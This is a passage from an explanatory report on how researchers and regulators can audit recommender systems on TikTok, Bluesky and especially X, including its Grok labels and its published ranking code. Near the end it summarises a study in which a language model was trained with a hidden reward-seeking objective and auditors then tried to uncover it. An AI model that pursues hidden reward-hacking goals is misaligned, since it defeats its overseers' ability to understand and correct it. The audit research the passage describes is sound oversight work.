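Even a well-run audit can soon be out of date. In early 2025, *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky et al., 2025) repeated audits that others had carried out several years before. The earlier audits had found that following an account affected recommendations most, but the new one found that watching videos for longer did.

Paired accounts that behaved identically also got very different videos. Their feeds had an average similarity of 10 per cent, compared with 35 per cent in one of the earlier audits, where 100 per cent means identical hashtags. With that much variation, a difference between two feeds means very little on its own. Mosnar and colleagues add that unless auditors publish the videos they encountered, nobody can later tell whether the algorithm changed or only the content did.

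TikTok also changed its web pages several times during the audit, which broke the software, and it banned five of the accounts before the audit ended and 15 more afterwards. When the researchers requested the accounts' data, they found that TikTok had recorded what the accounts watched but not most of their likes and follows, so the ranker may never have received those signals. The repeat took about nine months of work.

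X is changing at least as fast. It published a new weight for "not interested" four times between late September and early December 2026, so an audit as long as Morosini and colleagues' could easily have included a release. Personalisation also makes auditing harder because there is no standard feed to compare against. An auditor who sees more political posts in December than in October has to consider a new model, new weights, the accounts' longer histories and the news as possible causes.

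### When everyone gets the new ranking

If the tone labels from Instagram's language model reduced the reach of blunt political posts by 10 per cent for everyone, heavy users, light users and researchers' test accounts would all see the same percentage drop in these posts, so comparing the groups would not reveal it.

Comparing Instagram users with people who have never used it would not isolate the platform's influence, because the two groups differ in age, interests and much else. They also influence each other, which is a problem even in the randomised experiments that Pappalardo and colleagues reviewed.

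Influence is easier to detect if a company introduces a new model in some countries months before others, because researchers can compare how public debate or purchases change in each. This could capture effects that spread between people within a country. But there would be only a few countries to compare, and the company might pick the first ones for reasons that also affect debate or purchases there.

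Researchers can also compare posts instead of people. *Whose Posts Get Ranked* (2026) examined 64,853 sets of posts with identical text across 250 feeds on Bluesky, where independent operators run their own rankings. In 33 per cent of the sets, a feed returned one copy and left out another. Authors whose posts a feed had never returned before faced a penalty of 0.061 in reciprocal rank (1 divided by a post's position), which would move a post from tenth place to about 26th. This method works even if everyone gets the same ranking, but it shows only which posts the ranking favours, not how it affects readers.

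### Designs that would do better

Cloning accounts would remove much of the noise in comparisons between feeds. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) recorded the data that TikTok's app sent while one account watched videos. They sent matching data from new accounts, so that TikTok treated them as having watched the same videos. They also found a way to request an account's next 200 videos without signalling any interest in them. In a test, four clones received about as many cooking videos as the original account, and far more than accounts with no history.

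Researchers can use cloned accounts to change one thing while keeping the account history the same. In one test, cooking videos made up 30.5 per cent of the feed for clones that kept watching them, 16 per cent for clones that skipped them and 4.75 per cent for clones that marked them "not interested". Auditors could also keep a set of clones with the same history and request their feeds before and after a release. This would rule out changes in the accounts' behaviour as the cause of any difference in the feeds, but new videos on the platform could still be the cause.

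An experiment that varies only the wording of posts could point more directly to a language model. Researchers could write pairs of posts with the same content, one in plain prose and one polished by a language model, and randomly decide which account publishes which. They would measure how many feeds each post reaches before anyone has reacted to it. A ranker that relies only on reactions would have no basis for treating the two differently at that stage. A consistent gap would therefore suggest that some component processes the text, although it might be a simple spam filter. The Bluesky results show that even identical posts can do better or worse depending on who publishes them, which is why the random assignment matters.

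Repeated tests reduce false alarms only if the detector's errors are independent from one test to the next. If they are, and the auditor in the earlier example tests all 585 flagged feeds again, the detector should flag about 81 of the 90 steered feeds and 25 of the 495 ordinary ones. About 77 per cent of the remaining alarms would then be right, up from 15 per cent. But a detector that mistakes sports rivalries for political hostility will make the same mistake on a sports fan's feed every time.

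When researchers know about a change, they can register their test in advance, stating the date, the posts and the measure they will use. If they instead test 20 well-separated dates, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

Suppose X announces that a new Grok label for posts that fish for replies ("reply bait") will take effect on a certain day. Researchers could choose such posts themselves, along with ordinary posts from similar accounts, and start recording views several weeks earlier. If typical views fell from 200 to 120 for the reply bait and from 180 to 162 for the ordinary posts, the two groups would have kept 60 and 90 per cent of their views respectively. Relative to ordinary posts, the reply bait would have lost a third of its reach (0.6 / 0.9 ≈ 0.67). An outage that affected both groups equally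 would cancel out of this comparison, but a cut on the same day in the weight that the ranking system gives to replies would not.

Ibrahim and Girmay recommend that researchers also publish the results of every reasonable analysis and state how large an effect had to be for their study to detect it. In their own data, 19 of 24 reasonable analyses gave a significant result, but those 19 did not all show the same side having the advantage.

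## Inspecting the code, the model and the platform's own data

Outside tests can reveal a tilt in a feed, but finding its cause usually requires looking inside the system. X has published more of its ranking code than other large platforms, so it is the best case for judging how much an inspector can learn that way.

### Reading X's 2025 code backwards

Few researchers have tried this kind of inspection. Bekavac and Mayer cite a review of 176 algorithm audits. Only one of them inspected source code, and it dealt with news apps.

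Their own audit covers the twitter/the-algorithm repository as it stood after a large update in September 2025. It does not cover xai-org/x-algorithm, the rewritten system that X began publishing in January 2026.

That release has about 615,000 lines of code, and much of what drives the feed isn't in it. Bekavac and Mayer therefore began with the finished feed and worked backwards, much as one might trace a river to its sources:

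1. They listed the components that X's public statements described as live or recently changed, such as Grok's labels and paid verification.
2. They found the code that assembles the feed and followed its connections to each of these components.
3. They checked whether the feed's code could reach each component, and set aside any it could not.
4. They followed every input upstream until they either found its origin or reached something missing from the release.
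5. They graded each component by how much of it an outsider can inspect, and recorded each missing piece as a dead-end.

The reachability check in step 3 prevents false discoveries. Some files in the release, left over from 2023, refer to filters against posts from "competitor" accounts and links. The 2025 feed doesn't run these files, but a reader who skipped the check might report that X hides its rivals' posts. Bekavac and Mayer counted 36 such references to settings that no longer exist. They could check only the connections in the published code, though, and X may run something different.

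They sorted the components that passed the check into four classes.

| Class | What an outsider can inspect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I: fully inspectable | The logic and its settings | The rule that drops posts older than 48 hours |
| II: parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values X uses | The factor that lowers the scores of strangers' posts |
| III: interface only | The request to an outside component and the kind of answer it returns | Grok's annotations |
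| IV: opaque | Only a name | The list of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into the feed |

Suppose a paying subscriber's reply is a candidate for the feed of someone who doesn't follow the subscriber. An outside model predicts 15 reactions to it (class III), and the code combines them using weights that X sets elsewhere (class II). The code then multiplies the score by two factors, one because the reader doesn't follow the author and one because the post is a reply. Both factors are 0.75 by default, so unless X has changed them, the post keeps 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 of its original score. An outsider can follow every step of this calculation but can't work out the score of any real post.

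### The gaps in the release

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead-ends, places where running code depends on something the release does not contain. The missing pieces include both ranking models, the prompts and definitions behind Grok's labels, and the settings that turn whole components on or off.

The code lists 30 ranking weights, all with a default of 0.0. If X used those defaults, every post would score zero, so X must supply other values when the system runs. Someone reading the code can therefore see which reactions X can count, but not which ones raise a post's score.

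When the Grok component is on, it attaches 13 annotations to every post. They include labels for gore, spam, violence and low quality, and a score for "slop". Four filters can remove posts based on these labels, and the annotations also go into the ranking model. The release doesn't define "slop" or "low quality", because the code receives only Grok's results.

A label's name is weak evidence of what it covers. Bekavac and Mayer give an example from Muse, Meta's personal agent, based on files that someone had posted online. Muse's "safety blocklist" of web addresses included the sites of the New York Times, the BBC and the Associated Press.

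One of Grok's annotations classifies each post's politics as left, right or neutral. A comment in the code describes this label as a metric that does not affect recommendations. The audit supports this for the release, where no filter, score adjustment or model input uses the label. But the code can log, by user ID, how many left, right and neutral posts each person received. This logging is off by default, and outsiders can't see whether X has turned it on or which unpublished systems use the records.

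Such a label can have a legitimate use, since a company would need something like it to notice political drift in its own feed. But like the flags for party and owner in the 2023 code, it could still affect the ranking indirectly if the company used it to decide which versions to launch.

The audit also found that the explicit multipliers that boosted paid subscribers' posts in 2023 no longer run in the 2025 code, but the ranking model still receives the author's subscription status as an input. The model may have learned to favour subscribers, penalise them or ignore their status.

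Bekavac and Mayer used Claude models to help search the code and checked every claim themselves. They can say which mechanisms exist in the release, but not how often X uses them or how much they change anyone's feed.

### What X has published since

The January 2026 release also left out the weights, as Leibniz-HBI noted. The August release included them, but not everything else the audit had found missing. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes TechCrunch's estimate that the August release made the public code 10 to 15 times larger.

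| | 2025 code | August 2026 code |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking weights | Placeholders of 0.0 | Working values |
| Ranking model's design and training code | Missing | Published, with a small demonstration model |
| Live model's learned parameters | Missing | Missing |
| Prompts for the language model's labels | Missing | Missing |

The published weights are easy to misread. According to Antipov, X gave a predicted like a weight of 0.5 and a predicted report a weight of −234, and people concluded that one report would cancel 468 likes. The next day X added a note explaining that the weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of actual likes and reports. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If the probability of a like is p, the two terms are

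like: 0.5 × p

report: less than 234 × p / 1000 = 0.234 × p in size

For a typical post, the predicted reports cancel less than half of what the predicted likes add to its score. The weights are of little use for working out a post's score without the predictions, which come from a model that X hasn't released.

#### The missing prompts

X leaves the prompts for its labelling models out of its published code to make the system harder to game. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability*, a blogger's reading of the August code, describes a spam detector that depends on one of these prompts. A language model reads a thread of replies and flags any that look like coordinated spam. Fixed rules then remove some of these flags, for example if the thread's author has already answered the suspected account. A reply that remains flagged gets a ranking score of zero and a label that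 can limit its visibility.

The code also shows that the detector ignores threads started by accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers, and skips replies from government accounts and from accounts with a high internal reputation score. Anyone can read and criticise these exemptions, but the instructions that tell the model what to look for are in the missing prompt.

X's reason for withholding prompts, the risk of gaming, is serious. Narayanan raised this risk in his Knight First Amendment Institute essay on the 2023 release. A spammer who had the prompt could test replies against a similar model until one passed. This is a reason not to publish the prompts, but it is a much weaker reason not to show them to a few researchers who agree to keep them secret.

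#### A tool for users

X has also begun testing Under the Hood, a tool that lets people download a summary of the labels X applied to their account and posts over the past month. It is available to a random group of accounts at least a year old, according to Social Media Today. People with access who suspect that X is hiding their posts can check some of the possible reasons.

Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Demoted, but not labelled* reports that X's reply-spam system can demote some accounts without attaching the label that the tool displays. A user whose account was demoted this way could download their file, find no label, and wrongly conclude that the account had not been demoted.

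*What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August code, lists further omissions, including some rule files, several cut-off values that X replaced with 9.99, and the auction that selects advertisements. Without the auction code, outsiders can't test whether advertising income affects the choice of ordinary posts.

### Checking that the published code is the code that runs

Musk has promised that outside reviewers will compare the public code with the live system. Pensler writes that some researchers, whom X did not name, saw the code before its August release. Seeing the code early does not amount to comparing it with the live system, and Onyx Digital Intelligence concluded in August that nobody outside X could make that comparison without the live model's parameters.

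A proper check would require X's cooperation. An inspector could choose real feed requests at random and obtain the inputs and stored labels that X had used for each. The inspector would then run them through the published code with the live model, and compare the result with the feed that each person received. If a hidden rule affected 1 per cent of requests, a random sample of 300 would include at least one affected request with probability

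1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

A rule that boosted a single account could affect far fewer requests, so the inspector would also have to pick some requests deliberately, such as those where the owner's posts were candidates.

An inspector needs the stored labels. Bekavac and Mayer point out that Grok labels each post once and the system keeps the result, but the model might label the same post differently on a second run. New labels could therefore differ from the stored ones for reasons unrelated to a hidden rule.

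Even a successful check would soon be out of date, because X keeps changing its weights. Bekavac and Mayer recommend that platforms number their public releases to match the live versions, so that auditors know which system their findings describe.

### When the judgement is inside a trained model

Even a verified copy of the code doesn't show most of the reasons for a post's position, because the predictions come from the model's learned parameters. If X retrained the model on data from a month when users were unusually angry, the feed could change without any change to the code.

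xAI describes its demonstration model as a miniature with two transformer layers and embeddings of 256 numbers. The live model is larger. An outsider can run the miniature to learn how the parts fit together, but it may rank a particular post quite differently than the live model does.

Researchers can still use public code to test the scoring formula. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* rebuilt X's 2023 ranking system in a simulation based on posts about the 2024 American election. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33 per cent of reactions to posts linking to low-credibility sources and 46 per cent of reactions to posts linking to high-credibility sources. The low-credibility posts got a larger share of their engagement from quick reactions such as likes and reposts, which can make up for fewer replies in a weighted sum.

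Changing the weights did little to reduce the extra exposure of low-credibility posts, and sometimes increased it. Lowering the score of any post with too few predicted replies and quotes worked much better. But the simulation had to use its own version of the ranking model, so the result gives X a reason to test the idea but doesn't show how well it would work in X's feed.

#### Definitions and error rates for labels

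An auditor examining a language model that labels posts needs the definition of each label and a record of how often the model gets it wrong. Bekavac and Mayer recommend that platforms disclose both, along with the prompts. In the YouTube experiment, an auditor could not have told from the label's name how many videos GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged.

A single error rate can also hide unequal treatment. Suppose a label wrongly marks 2 per cent of good posts in standard English as low quality, and 6 per cent of good posts in a dialect that makes up a tenth of the total. The overall rate is

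0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.4 per cent

This looks acceptable, although dialect writers are three times as likely to be affected by an error. The platform would have to report errors separately for different languages, topics and political sides, using posts that people had checked.

#### Changing one input

An auditor can also test the ranking model without understanding its internal calculations, by changing one input and comparing the scores. To find out whether subscribers have an advantage, Bekavac and Mayer suggest scoring matched posts with the subscription input switched on and off. If the average score were 0.22 with it on and 0.20 with it off, subscription would raise the score by 10 per cent. The same test would work for a Grok label such as "low quality".

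This test can miss an indirect preference. If subscribers also post more often, the model could favour frequent posters and so favour subscribers, even if switching the badge made no difference. An auditor also cannot switch off something that was never a separate input, such as how polished a post's prose is, and would instead have to rewrite the posts and score both versions.

#### Looking inside the model

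Interpretability research tries to work out what a model's internal numbers represent. *How do recommender systems learn political opinions?* (Faverjon, Cointet and Ramaciotti, 2026) applied this idea to a recommender trained on posts shared by nearly 40,000 X users. The model's internal numbers placed users along a political line from left to right, independently of their age and gender. The researchers then altered those positions and measured how the recommendations changed in political leaning, variety and relevance.

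With access to a live ranker, an auditor could look for a similar line and alter it to test how much the feed depends on it. Finding such a line wouldn't prove that the ranker was unfair. People's politics affect what they share, so a model that predicts sharing well will probably represent politics in some way. Altering the line would be more informative than finding it, because the auditor could see how the model uses that information.

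The best-known test of how much access helps people inspect a language model is *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, a 2025 experiment by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. They trained a model to do whatever it believed the scoring systems used in AI training would reward, including odd habits such as adding chocolate to recipes that didn't need it. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not.

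Four teams are too few to measure how much the access helped, and their skills may have differed. The researchers had also planted one clear objective, whereas a tilt in a feed may come from many small preferences that nobody planted. Still, the result suggests that outside researchers who can only question a model or only look at a feed may miss things they could find with better access.

The successful teams searched the training data, studied the model's internal activity and tried to provoke revealing answers. Searching the data should be the easiest of these methods to apply to feeds. A ranker trained on clicks can't answer questions, but an auditor could search its training examples for labels that favour one kind of post.

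### What the platform can measure

A platform's staff have the code, the models and the records, but an A/B test shows only the outcomes someone chose to measure. A test that measured only engagement would have missed the change in feelings that Piccardi and colleagues found on X.

Adding more measures to a test would help. A team could record how much of the feed comes from new authors or goes to each political side, and survey a sample of users about how they feel.

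If the company kept records of what each test group saw, it could also go back and label old and new feeds with the same model, so that a change of labeller would not be mistaken for a change in the feed. The records would have to include the posts as well as the counts, and users may have deleted some posts since.

#### Holdout groups

Two published comparisons show how useful a holdout group can be. One is Facebook's long test of its quality terms. The other, which is closer to a search for unnoticed influence, is Twitter's comparison of its ranked feed with a chronological one. Bekavac and Mayer note that Twitter found ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the left in six of seven countries. Its staff could therefore detect a political tilt that no user could have seen in a single feed.

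Neither comparison isolated the effect of a language model. The published tests of Kuaishou's newer recommenders lasted about one to two weeks, which is too short to measure slow changes.

A company that wanted to separate the effect of a language model's labels from that of a new ranker could keep two holdout groups:

| Group | Ranker | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Most users | New | Language model |
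| First holdout | New | Old classifier |
| Second holdout | Old | Old classifier |

Comparing most users with the first holdout would show the effect of the language model's labels. Comparing the two holdouts would show the effect of the new ranker with the old labels. A single holdout on the old system would combine the two effects, which could cancel each other out.

Long holdouts also have problems. If the old ranker keeps learning from everyone's clicks, it also learns from habits that the new ranker created, and the two systems become more alike. If it stops learning, it soon goes out of date, which makes the new ranker look better than it is. People also leave the platform, and those who remain may be the ones who liked their feed. If a fifth of a group leaves each year, 64 per cent remain after two years (0.8 × 0.8). The company should compare everyone it originally assigned to each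 group, including those who left.

Like an A/B test, a holdout misses effects that spread through society. The company also decides whether to run the test and whether to publish the result, so an executive who expects an embarrassing result can choose not to run it.

### What European law can compel

The EU's Digital Services Act takes some of these decisions away from the company. Article 34 requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create for society, such as harm to elections or public debate, and Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks. The law names recommender system design as one source of risk. A platform that had never measured whether its language model biased the ranking of political posts would find it hard to argue that it had assessed this risk properly.

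Article 40 lets regulators demand that a platform explain the design and logic of its recommender, and lets approved researchers request non-public data to study these risks. Bekavac and Mayer point out that the article neither mentions nor excludes source code. Platforms can ask to change a request that would create significant security vulnerabilities, according to Onyx Digital Intelligence, and X might use this to resist handing over prompts.

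Bekavac and Mayer intend their list of dead-ends as a guide to such requests. For the political label, they would ask for these items:

- the live settings that determine which Grok annotations affect filtering and ranking
- the prompts and definitions, with the accuracy of each label
- the setting of the logging switch, and a list of the systems that receive the logs
- a sample of stored annotations

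A request this specific is harder to answer with a general description than a request for "the algorithm" would be.

Other articles give ordinary users some rights. According to the Onyx Digital Intelligence blog, Article 17 requires a platform to give reasons when it restricts the visibility of someone's post, and Article 15 requires it to publish indicators of the accuracy and error rate of its automated moderation. On this reading, neither article requires it to publish prompts or model parameters, though a court might interpret them differently.

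#### Enforcement against X

In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, partly for failing to give researchers proper access to data. X is challenging the fine in court.

The case also shows how slow enforcement is. The Commission published its preliminary findings on the checkmarks in July 2024, almost 17 months before the fine. During that time, X added Grok to its moderation, labelling and ranking code.

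The Commission has since turned to the ranking itself. In January 2025 it ordered X to hand over internal documents about its recommender and to preserve records of any changes through the end of that year, which covers Grok's introduction. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into Grok and extended its existing case to X's switch to a Grok-based recommender. That investigation was still under way in mid-August, according to Onyx Digital Intelligence. Investigators could use the preserved records to compare the feed before and after Grok, if X also kept the old models.

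Inspection could also affect who is legally responsible. American and European law both protect platforms, within limits, from liability for what their users post. Bekavac and Mayer argue that this protection covers users' posts but not the platform's own design decisions. This is unsettled in American law because the Supreme Court declined in 2023 to decide whether the protection extends to recommendations. If an audit traced a political tilt to a label the company had defined or a weight it had set, the company could not easily blame its users. The company would have a better defence if the tilt came from a model that had learned from users' clicks, though it would still have chosen to train the model that way.
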